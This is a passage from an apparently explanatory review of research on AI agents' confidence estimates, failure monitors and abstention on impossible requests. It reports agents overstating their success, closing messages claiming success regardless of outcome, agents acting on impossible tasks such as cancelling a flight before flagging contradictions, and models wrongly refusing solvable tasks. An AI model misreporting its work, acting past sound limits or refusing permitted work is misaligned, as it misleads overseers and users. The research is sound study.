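The developers of all three models have since replaced them, and success rates have risen. That alone narrows the gap between predicted and actual success for a model that always gives high estimates. The newer results vary widely by model. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks before acting. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

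In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), agents answered research questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all of its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Those answers averaged about 98% confidence, but about 82% were right. This 16-point gap is much smaller than the gaps in the coding study, but users still can't use Sol's confidence to pick out its wrong answers, because it is similarly high for nearly all of them. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely and was close to calibrated, though it became mildly overconfident when the evidence was harder to find.

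Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also had agents estimate their own scores on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. The official score is the share of hidden tests that the new program passes. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average, often predicting about 80% regardless of the result. GPT-5.6 Sol estimated scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. Opus 5 usually underestimated its score by more than ten points, and estimated 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

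Underrating good work is a safer error than overrating bad work, but Opus 5 can make both errors. On a task to rebuild PHP, a programming language, both Sol and Opus 5 detected that the work had gone badly but still predicted scores of about 70%. The actual scores were 7% and 14.5%. A reviewer who relied on Opus 5's predictions might spend time on excellent programs that it had underrated by ten points, and would still badly misjudge the PHP rebuild, which hardly worked.

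The largest recent gap between predicted and actual success comes from mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled 10% of them. Open research problems are much harder to judge than bug reports. The selection also matters, because tasks with the highest estimates are more likely to be overestimated. A team that lets a coding agent choose its work from a long list of tickets should expect some of the same effect. The estimates were still of some use for ranking problems, since those the model solved tended to have higher estimates than those it didn't.

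### Reading the model's internal state

If stated confidence is poor, the model's activations may hold a better signal. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, built a probe for agents that solve small programming tasks in up to ten turns. It works as follows:

1. Each time the agent finishes writing an action, such as a shell command, record the activations in the model's last layer.
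2. Average these records over the whole run, leaving out the final "submit".
3. Compress the average to 64 numbers that keep as much of the variation between runs as possible.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts success from those numbers, and correct its output with Platt scaling.

The tests covered three open models on command-line, database and Python tasks that were not used to train the probe. AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the probe, from 0.45 to 0.70 for a score based on token probabilities, and from 0.58 to 0.80 for a classifier that also used how those probabilities changed during the run. In all nine combinations of model and task type, the best AUROC came from either this probe or a second one, which tracks how far the activations move between steps. The comparison left out the models' stated confidence, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear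 how much a probe would add for a leading model.

The Django problem applies here too. Each model attempted each task only once, so the probe may have learned to recognise hard tasks rather than failing runs. Such a probe would still help a developer decide whether to merge a finished patch or read it first, because a task's difficulty helps predict failure. It wouldn't help a developer decide whether to stop a run and restart the same task, because the task would be just as hard the second time.

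For this second use, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues worked out how good a monitor has to be by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counting the tasks solved. Stopping runs early helped only when the monitor's AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93, far above the near-chance level of early monitors. The threshold is high because stopping a run that would have succeeded loses a solved task, while stopping a failing run saves only its remaining tokens. Information about task difficulty helped far more. With a budget of two million tokens, an agent that chose tasks partly by another model's success on them solved 162, compared with 53 when it took them in turn. This comparison somewhat favors the choosing agent, which also knew in advance how many tokens each task used on average.

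Better agents may be harder to monitor. Across 17 models, the AUROC within a task fell as capability rose, from 0.83 for the weakest model to 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Weak agents seem to fail visibly, by repeating themselves or producing many error messages, whereas a strong agent's failing run can look just like a successful one.

Waiting longer before judging helps somewhat. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) trains a monitor on the activations and also trains it to predict how the tests are progressing. The user sets the share of successful runs that the monitor may wrongly stop, which determines the alarm threshold. With that share at 5%, the monitor cut token use by 15% to 20%, according to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, but it raises no alarm in the first 20 steps. Stated confidence is also slow to become useful on long tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents'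 average stated confidence halfway through was 77%, while 31% of runs succeeded.

### Giving the agent a way to check

Agents may predict their results badly partly because they seldom test them. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) studied this on long scientific tasks, such as working out from images how far a galaxy's light has shifted towards red, or predicting how RNA molecules fold. To do well, an agent had to find and run a published specialist model. In half the setups, it also had to predict its own score. The team ran thousands of trials with three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, varying the instructions, the time limit and the information available.

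The agents were overconfident on average, and the smallest model was the most overconfident. More information about the task reduced the error, and a full recipe for the task reduced it most. Letting the model reason before acting made almost no difference, and neither did prompting it to verify. Under the strictest wording, which told the agent not to submit unless its own check was convincing, 22% of runs compared the answer with reference data, up from 19% without the instruction. About three quarters of runs checked only the format of the answer.

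The team then gave two models a tool that scored the current answer against the correct solution. The share of runs with a real check roughly tripled, scores rose on every task, and the gap between predicted and actual scores shrank sharply. Some of the improvement in prediction is automatic, because an agent that has just looked up its score will predict it well. In real use, the tool would be something weaker, such as a set of tests or some examples with known answers. Still, the result suggests that developers who want better confidence scores should first give the agent tests to run, and only then try rewording the prompt. It also matters for interpreting the bug-finding review, where the reviewers could read the code but not run it.

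Forecasts made before the work starts have limited accuracy because the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each setup five times, and in 42% of setups the agent finished in some runs but not others. If an agent succeeds on half of its attempts at a task, the correct forecast is 50%, and understanding the task better won't show which attempts will succeed.

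### Ratings and approval steps in coding products

Several products now act on a confidence rating. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) introduced green, yellow and red ratings for the company's coding agent, Devin. A rating appears at the start of a session and again after Devin has made a plan. If the rating isn't green, Devin asks clarifying questions. For backlog tickets, Cognition says green means Devin can do the task alone, yellow means it has questions, and red means a human engineer should take it.

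The company reports that tasks rated green are twice as likely to lead to a merged change as tasks rated red. That could mean merge rates of 80% and 40%, or of 20% and 10%, and a developer would treat those two agents very differently. If the rates are 60% and 30% and the two colours are equally common, the AUROC is 0.65, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5's when it predicts its success before starting work. Two in five green tasks would still not lead to a merged change. Such a rating can help a developer decide which tickets to hand over, but they would still need to read the result.

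An agent's default when nobody responds matters as much as the rating. In the 2025 announcement, Devin waits for approval when its confidence in the plan is low and otherwise goes ahead. Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, a later documentation page, describes a default in which Devin waits thirty seconds for feedback and then starts work, unless the user has clicked "Wait for my approval". Devin can therefore start on a plan that nobody has reviewed. This does little harm when the code is on a separate branch, since a person can still reject the patch.

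GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* describes a more cautious approach for agents that sort bug reports. The agent rates its confidence in each proposed change, such as adding a label or closing a report, as high, medium or low. By default, only high-confidence changes take effect automatically, and the rest wait for a person's approval. The scheme doesn't cover code, and GitHub calls it "a workflow convenience, not a security control" because an agent with permission to edit reports can bypass the approval step.

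Greptile, a code review tool, has a beta feature that approves patches automatically. A patch needs a "confidence score" of 5 out of 5, which Greptile calculates from the problems it found, the complexity of the change and its fit with the existing code. The score grades the patch and isn't tied to a success rate. A separate setting caps the risk of the changes that the tool may approve. This cap corresponds to the harm from failure in the threshold rule. If the user sets no cap, a database migration needs the same score as a corrected typo. Greptile recommends the feature only for low-risk changes, and lets teams list files that always need a human reviewer. When the tool withholds approval, it gives no explanation and the patch stays in the queue for ordinary review. This default is safe as long as the project requires a person's approval before merging.

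How often users reject approval requests also depends on where the requests fall in the work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action.

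## Long plans: why confident steps do not make a reliable plan

A common shortcut for scoring a long plan is to multiply the confidence scores of its steps. If the plan for the database move has 20 steps and the tool assigns 95% confidence to each, the product is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Each step would need about 99.5% confidence for the product to reach 90%.

The multiplication is correct if the steps succeed or fail independently, but they often don't. In their survey of uncertainty in agents, Lin and colleagues give a counterexample with two steps. Each step works half the time and has a confidence score of 50%, so both scores are perfectly calibrated, and their product is 25%. But if one coin toss decides both steps, the plan's chance of success could be different. If both steps need heads, the plan succeeds 50% of the time. If one needs heads and the other needs tails, it never succeeds.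 The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can give the right answer for both. In real plans, failures often happen together, as they did for the short-staffed team in the ten-task project.

The product is exact if each factor is the chance that a step works given that every earlier step worked. Call this chance q_k for step k, and call the step's overall success rate p_k. Lin and colleagues prove that, for a plan of T steps,

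|P(all steps work) − p_1 × … × p_T| ≤ |q_2 − p_2| + … + |q_T − p_T|.

Each step has an overall success rate and a success rate when every earlier step has worked. Multiplying the overall rates misestimates the plan's chance of success by at most the sum of the differences between these two rates at each step. Suppose each of 20 steps works 95% of the time overall, but each step after the first works 97% of the time when every earlier step has worked. The plan then succeeds 53% of the time, while multiplying the overall rates gives 36%. The error is 17 points, and the bound is 38. The bound gets looser as plans get longer. In a typical 20-step case, a correlation of about 0.13 between each step's success and the success of all earlier steps raises the bound above 100 points, which makes it uninformative.

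The bound applies to true success rates. A tool that multiplies its stated confidences instead also compounds any overconfidence in them. Lin and colleagues tested this on chains of four quiz questions. The expected calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the multiplied confidences. In the one set of chains where errors were measurably linked, overconfidence changed the product by 47 points, while the link changed it by 5.

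The calculation also assumes that nobody can repair a failed step, but an agent can still finish the task by retrying the command or changing its plan.

### Calibration at checkpoints

A more direct method is to prompt the agent at every step to estimate the probability that the whole task will succeed, then compare these forecasts with the result. This doesn't require judging individual steps or assuming that failures are final. Lin and colleagues' measure, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), treats each forecast as a checkpoint, pairs it with the outcome of its run, and computes the ECE over all the pairs.

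Pooling the checkpoints can hide serious errors. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, succeeds at 70, and always forecasts a 60% chance of success. Fifty runs finish early, all successfully, and only 20 of the other 50 succeed. Every run has one early checkpoint, and the 50 longer runs also have a late one. The agent is 10 points underconfident at the early checkpoints, where the success rate is 70%, and 20 points overconfident at the late ones, where it is 40%. But 90 of the 150 pooled forecasts, or 60%, belong to successful runs, so the TC-ECE is zero. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the average forecast minus the success rate separately for early and late steps.

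They did this for four models on two kinds of task. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and the agents had up to six steps to answer. ALFWorld simulates household chores in text, and the agents had up to 50 steps. Positive gaps in the table mean overconfidence.

| Model and task | Success rate | Early gap (points) | Late gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
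| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models were badly overconfident late in their runs, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. Qwen2.5-32B's pooled calibration error (TC-ECE) was just 0.125. Recalibrating all its forecasts together reduced this error to 0.028 but left its late overconfidence almost unchanged.

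This is probably partly because successful runs tend to finish early. Most of the runs still going at step 45 are failing ones, and the forecasts don't fall enough to reflect this. By contrast, the coding agents in the previous section seemed to become less confident as they worked. That study compared runs at the same fraction of their length, so successful runs did not drop out of the comparison.

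### How strongly errors are linked

ALFWorld includes a planner that can work out the remaining steps from any position, so Lin and colleagues could check every action. They first counted an action as correct if it didn't lengthen the remaining plan. Among repeats of the same game, the correlation between taking a correct action and having made no earlier mistakes was 0.035 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.021 for Llama, and the Llama figure could be due to chance. When they counted only actions that made progress as correct, the correlations rose to 0.395 and 0.265. The measured link therefore depends heavily on the definition of a correct action.

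Even with the lenient definition, multiplying the success rates of individual steps gave too low an estimate for long runs. For Qwen, the product of the true rates over 20 steps is 49%, but 62% of its runs had no error by then. Over 50 steps, the product is 14%, but 27% of runs had no error.

The agents' first errors came early, about a third of the way through a run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both models were about 85% confident in the wrong action. The agents later got back to where they had been in roughly six out of ten runs with an error, but only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents used to undo their errors. The assumption that failures are final was wrong for most of these runs, but it predicted their outcomes fairly well because the agents had a limited number of steps.

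### A baseline that knows only the step number

Lin and colleagues also compared the forecasts with a baseline that predicts success from the step number alone. On ALFWorld, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen and 0.768 for Llama, while the models' own forecasts had AUROCs of 0.533 and 0.293. Llama's forecasts ranked runs worse than chance because they tended to be higher in runs that failed. Recalibration brought Llama's TC-ECE below 0.001, but only by making the forecasts nearly constant, with an AUROC of 0.498.

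The step-number baseline works well on ALFWorld because hard chores take longer. Qwen averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of chore and succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 46 steps and 13.5% success on the hardest type. On HotpotQA, two thirds of Qwen2.5-32B's runs took exactly three steps, so the step number carried little information. The model's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.591 against 0.562 for the baseline, too small a difference to show which is better. Gemini's forecasts ranked its runs clearly better than the baseline did but were much worse calibrated. Stated confidence can therefore add information on some tasks, but an AUROC for a long-running agent is hard to interpret without comparing it to this baseline.

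### Scoring a finished run

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) took the usual scores for single answers and adapted them to whole runs. They tested five models on 478 tasks that involved calling software tools. Most of the tasks were simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. For each type of score, the table gives the average AUROC, using the best variant for each model and dataset.

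| Score | Extra work per task | Average best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | One model call | 0.691 |
| Agreement on the actions taken | Three reruns | 0.705 |
| Agreement on the outcome, judged by another model | Three reruns and three judgments | 0.686 |
| Agreement on the closing message | Three reruns | 0.603 |

These averages overstate how well the scores would work in practice, because a user would have to choose a variant before seeing the results. The choice matters most for token probabilities. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telephone tasks, averaging the probabilities of the model's actions over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.725, while using only the first turn gave 0.228. No rule for combining the turns worked everywhere, and 91 of the 240 results for token probabilities were below 0.5.

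Closing messages are a weak basis for comparison because an agent can report success regardless of what it did. Comparing outcomes also works poorly when an agent nearly always fails. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 11% of the telephone tasks, so most comparisons were between two failed runs, and the judged score's AUROC fell to 0.342. Self-assessment seems the best starting point for most teams because it did almost as well as the reruns and costs far less to run. But Bouchard and Chauhan computed every score after the run had ended, so their results don't show whether any of the scores could guide an agent while it works.

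### Training an agent on its outcomes

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to give better forecasts during the run. The agent attempts each task six times and states its confidence c at every step. Once an attempt ends, the training program rewards each of its steps with

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The average reward is highest when c equals the true chance of success. Another part of the reward is for completing the task, so the agent learns to act and to forecast together.

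An earlier version of the training used recorded runs of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 on text adventure games and from 0.46 to 0.85 in a simulated web shop. A predictor that used only the step number and the output length reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 on the same three tasks, beating the trained agent on all but the web shop.

When the agent trained on its own live runs in ALFWorld, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this improvement came from learning that success is rare. The agent succeeded in about 20% of runs, but only 6% of all steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs lasted longer. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, which would improve calibration even if the agent could not tell which runs would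 succeed.

The first three steps are a better test because the step number is useless there. AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, between 56% and 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49%. However, the agent had learned which tasks it would fail, not which attempts. Hathidara found no reliable improvement when comparing attempts at the same ALFWorld task. On the text adventures, there was some improvement in the first few steps but none over the whole run. The two Django tasks had the same limitation.

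### Whether stopping would help

Even when a forecast of failure is accurate, the right response depends on the intervention advantage, which is the expected benefit of stepping in rather than carrying on. Suppose two database migrations each have an 80% chance of failing. One is likely to fail because of a slow connection, and an engineer could switch to a faster one. The other is copying records that were already corrupted, so calling the engineer would achieve nothing and the tool should quit.

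Intervening can also ruin a run that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a monitor that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it raised an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, even the least harmful version cut one model's success rate from 64% to 38.5%, while another model was unaffected at best. If p is the agent's usual failure rate, r the share of failing runs that intervention rescues and d the share of successful runs that it ruins, then

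change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only when p is greater than d / (r + d).

In a trial with 50 ALFWorld tasks, intervening rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and ruined about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d), so it would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a gain, and on the full set of 202 tasks the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points. An agent with the same r and d that failed only half the time would lose 22 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a trial before switching on any monitor. Here the trial gives only a rough estimate of d, because an agent that fails 89% of the time succeeds on only five or six of 50 tasks.

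In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs to the same point and then compared the results of carrying on, handing over to an expert program, and quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Recalibration cannot separate these cases. Platt scaling cut one confidence score's expected calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 without improving the decisions.

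Zhang and colleagues then trained the same kind of predictor on the results of handing over instead of on failure. Its average loss compared with the best available action fell from 0.51 to 0.09. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the expert, a controller trained on the results of all the alternatives handed over 35% of the time and succeeded on 45% of tasks. A controller based on failure risk handed over 48% of the time and succeeded on 37%. The method needs tasks that developers can replay. The gains were also small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help available was having the same model check its answer.

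The value of an alarm also depends on the response to it. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, the coding study with a monitor for early failure, compared two ways of restarting after an alarm. Starting from scratch raised the share of solved problems only from 66.6% to 66.8%. Making the old attempt's edits available for optional use in the new one raised it to 71.8%. A team that only wants to save money can stop the run instead. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, saved 34% of a coding agent's tokens this way, but stopped about 14% of the runs that needed no intervention.

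Sometimes it is better to let the agent finish. On web research tasks, *Last Step Matters* found that stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.85 at the end of a run, but no score exceeded 0.60 halfway through. Agents often switch to another line of search, so their confidence halfway through may concern an approach they later drop. Restarting finished runs that ended with low confidence worked better than interrupting runs in progress, for a similar number of steps. Halfway through command-line tasks, stated confidence was more informative, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78, perhaps because changes to files make it harder to switch approach. Those lasting changes also make waiting riskier, as in the half-finished database move.

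## Requests that have no sound answer: do models decline or ask?

Nearly all the tasks so far were possible, even those the agents failed. Some requests can't be met as they stand, but a tool that always produces a plan will produce one anyway. In the database example, the new servers might have less disk space than the records need, so no plan would work. The request might also not say which servers to use, or it might rest on a false premise, such as that someone made a backup.

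Researchers test this behavior by taking a sound request, changing one thing so that no sound answer exists, and checking whether the model points out the problem. A model can err by inventing a plan for an impossible request or by rejecting a request that was fine. The test must include both sound and unsound requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

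### Planning problems with no solution

PlanBench, a set of planning tests from 2022, includes puzzles about stacking blocks. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, made 100 of these puzzles impossible by adding one more condition about which block must sit on which. Earlier models almost never called a puzzle unsolvable. They also tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It called 27% of the impossible puzzles unsolvable, wrote a full plan for 54%, and returned an empty plan without explanation for the other 19%. It didn't reject any of the 600 solvable puzzles.

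The results were worse when random strings replaced the meaningful names in the puzzles. The model identified 16% of the impossible puzzles, wrote full plans for another 79%, and wrongly rejected 11.5% of the solvable ones. At those rates, 58% of its rejections would be correct if half of all puzzles were impossible, but only 13% would be correct if one in ten were impossible.

Models have since become much better at finding plans. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro was competitive with the strongest conventional planning programs, even on disguised problems. But a model can be good at finding plans and still fail to notice when there isn't one. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) used 50 tasks, including some about assigning traffic to servers and patients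 to hospital beds. Ten were impossible, including one in which a server had less capacity than the traffic it had to take. With its best prompt, GPT-4o solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks but identified only three of the ten impossible ones.

Across all models and prompts, the systems identified 32 of 360 impossible cases and wrongly rejected one of 1,440 solvable ones. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately chose older models without reasoning training, so current models may well do better. For tasks like these, a conventional planner can prove that no plan exists, so a tool that can translate the request into formal rules doesn't have to rely on the model's judgment.

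### Agents with missing tools or details

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail that makes one sound and the other unsound. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the sound task and declines or asks on the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%. The table gives the percentage of pairs that three leading models got right in five of the eight categories, and their averages over all eight.

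| Problem with the unsound task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required detail is missing | 60.5 | 55.3 | 69.4 |
| The action is ambiguous | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| The constraints conflict | 40.6 | 68.6 | 63.5 |
| A necessary tool is missing | 75.4 | 80.0 | 96.7 |
| Evidence found during the work conflicts | 30.0 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Average over eight categories | 52.5 | 59.4 | 59.5 |

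Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so differences of ten points between models within a category could be noise. The two models with the best averages also behave differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 90.5% of the sound tasks and 65.4% of the unsound ones correctly, while Opus 4.7 handled 76.5% and 79.0%. Gemini would suit work where a bad plan is easy to undo, and Opus would suit work where mistakes are harder to reverse.

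Agents often failed to stop even when they had the information they needed to do so. In the categories where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures to abstain came after a tool had returned the evidence. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models cancelled it before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Agents were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only required a report.

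Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, focused on missing tools. They ran three strong models on existing tasks, found the tools that every successful run had used, and removed them. This produced 1,036 impossible tasks, though people who checked a sample judged only about 94% of it impossible. The prompt told each model to judge whether the task was feasible and to stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 still went ahead on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and the small Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. Of the nine models tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the largest share of the original tasks but went ahead on 54.6% of the impossible ones.

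Splitting the work between a planning agent and an executing agent cut the average rate of going ahead with impossible tasks from 54.6% to 17.5%. That is a large improvement, but the rate would also fall if the agents stopped more often on all tasks, including possible ones.

It isn't clear which kinds of flaw are hardest for models to notice. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 refused 80% of planning tasks with contradictory constraints but only 40% of those with missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72% and 19%, respectively. But in the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 did better with missing details than with conflicting constraints. The difficulty probably depends on how obvious the test designers made each flaw.

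Few of these tasks are engineering work. The server tasks come closest. Liu and colleagues also mention FixedBench, which tests whether coding agents take no action on a bug report when the bug is already fixed.

### Does reasoning help?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer, a false premise, or an answer that had changed since the model's training. Others were subjective, unclear about what the user wanted, or missing a key fact. In one example, a vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give the dog without stating its weight. For some of the maths and science questions, the researchers deleted everything before the final question.

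The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, as scored by an AI judge that matched human labels 88% of the time. This share ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical set. Larger models did little better. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained at about the same average rate.

Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on maths and science. Letting one of the models reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The reasoning often included doubts or made-up versions of the missing facts, but the model still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025)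 similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to indicate this.

Cheng and colleagues found the opposite in 2026, with a model's reasoning mode consistently helping it detect impossible tasks. Their models were newer, and their prompt required the model to decide whether a task was feasible before starting it. They also switched reasoning on and off in finished models, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning training. The 24% drop is therefore good evidence about two open models from early 2025, but not about reasoning in general.

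### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing partly because benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". For example, suppose two models each know 70 answers on a 100-question test and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. With one point per right answer, the model that admits when it doesn't know scores 70, while the one that guesses scores 76 on average, with 24 confident errors. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, a widely used coding test.

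They propose adding a confidence target t to the instructions of existing benchmarks. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Answering has a positive expected score only when p is greater than the target t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70%, it expects −0.2 and should abstain. In the test of 100 questions, the honest model still scores 70, while the guesser falls to 76 − 24 × 3 = 4. The rule is the same as the cost-based threshold for database moves, with c/L equal to 1 − t.

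Like the cost-based threshold, the penalty works only if the model's confidence is accurate. With t at 0.75, a coding agent that is 80% sure a patch works will submit it, but if the patch has only a 35% chance of working, the agent will lose 1.6 points on average. Repeated penalties during training might correct this overconfidence, but stating the penalty in a prompt probably wouldn't.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their scheme. The ideal penalty would reflect the real harm from an error, but that harm varies too much between users and applications to build into a general test. The scheme also treats all errors as equally serious, although a plan that wastes disk space does less harm than one that deletes records. It handles ambiguous requests poorly too, because the right answer can depend on something the user never said, yet a good clarifying question would earn zero,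 the same as giving up.

### Evidence from training and prompting

Kalai and colleagues support their proposal with theory and a review of benchmarks, not with a model trained under the penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for Kalai's explanation. They tested successive versions of one open model and found that abstention got worse after the last training stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. Other features of that stage could have caused the decline. The closest training experiment is Hathidara's reward for accurate confidence, which improved calibration largely by teaching the agents that success was rare.

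Prompting has more direct support. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request) listing the situations in which a model should not answer. It raised abstention in ordinary and reasoning models without a large increase in needless abstentions. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) describes a similar test in which models for controlling robots received impossible, contradictory or subjective orders. A defensive prompt raised the average abstention rate from about 12% to 82% for GPT 5.4 Mini and from about 19% to 92% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6. Such a prompt is easy to try, but a team should also count how many feasible orders the robot then refuses.

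### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

A refusal wastes the user's time if one more detail would have made the request clear. The kitchen robots used the probabilities of a few listed actions to decide when to ask, but an agent with only a single confidence score can't tell a vague request from a hard task.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report two numbers at every step. Request uncertainty is 0 if the goal is fully specified, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they didn't mention, and 1 if critical details are missing. Action confidence is the agent's estimate of how likely its next action is to help. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask for clarification. An agent with a clear but difficult request can therefore report low action confidence without having to ask the user for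 clarification.

The tests used a simulated web shop and ALFWorld's household chores. Matsnev made half the requests vague, for example by removing a product's colour or by changing "put a mug on the desk" to "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about a vague request, it received the original version. Five models each attempted 100 tasks of each kind.

Matsnev scored the questions by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of questions that were necessary and the share of vague requests that led to a question. On the chores, the average F1 was 0.68 with two numbers and 0.39 with a single confidence score. In the shop, the averages were 0.46 and 0.18. Using two numbers was much better than using one, but an agent that asked about every request would score 0.67, because half of its questions would be necessary and it would miss no vague request. The two-number method therefore scored only slightly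 higher than constant asking on the chores, and lower in the shop.

The method's main advantage is that it asks fewer needless questions, which F1 alone doesn't show. On the chores, 94% of GPT-5.1's questions were necessary, although it asked about only 48% of the vague requests. In the shop, GLM-4.7 asked about 83% of the vague requests, and 69% of its questions were necessary. GPT-OSS-120B decided correctly whether to ask in only 21% of shop tasks, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

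The best threshold also differed between models. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 on the chores improved DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88, but at 0.75 GPT-5.1 asked about only 4% of vague requests. A team would have to choose the threshold for each model by testing the model on requests known to be vague or clear.

Matsnev also checked whether action confidence predicted success. GPT-5.1 was overconfident with every method on every set of tasks, with an expected calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66. Matsnev concludes that the scores are useful for ranking runs but can't be read as probabilities without recalibration. Run length can also inflate the ranking results. On the chores, multiplying the confidence scores across a run gave an AUROC of 0.90 for the two-number method, but multiplying random numbers in the same way gave 0.94, because the product, like the step-number baseline, mostly measured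 how long the run was. On a set of simulated websites, the real scores did better than random ones, with an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.52.

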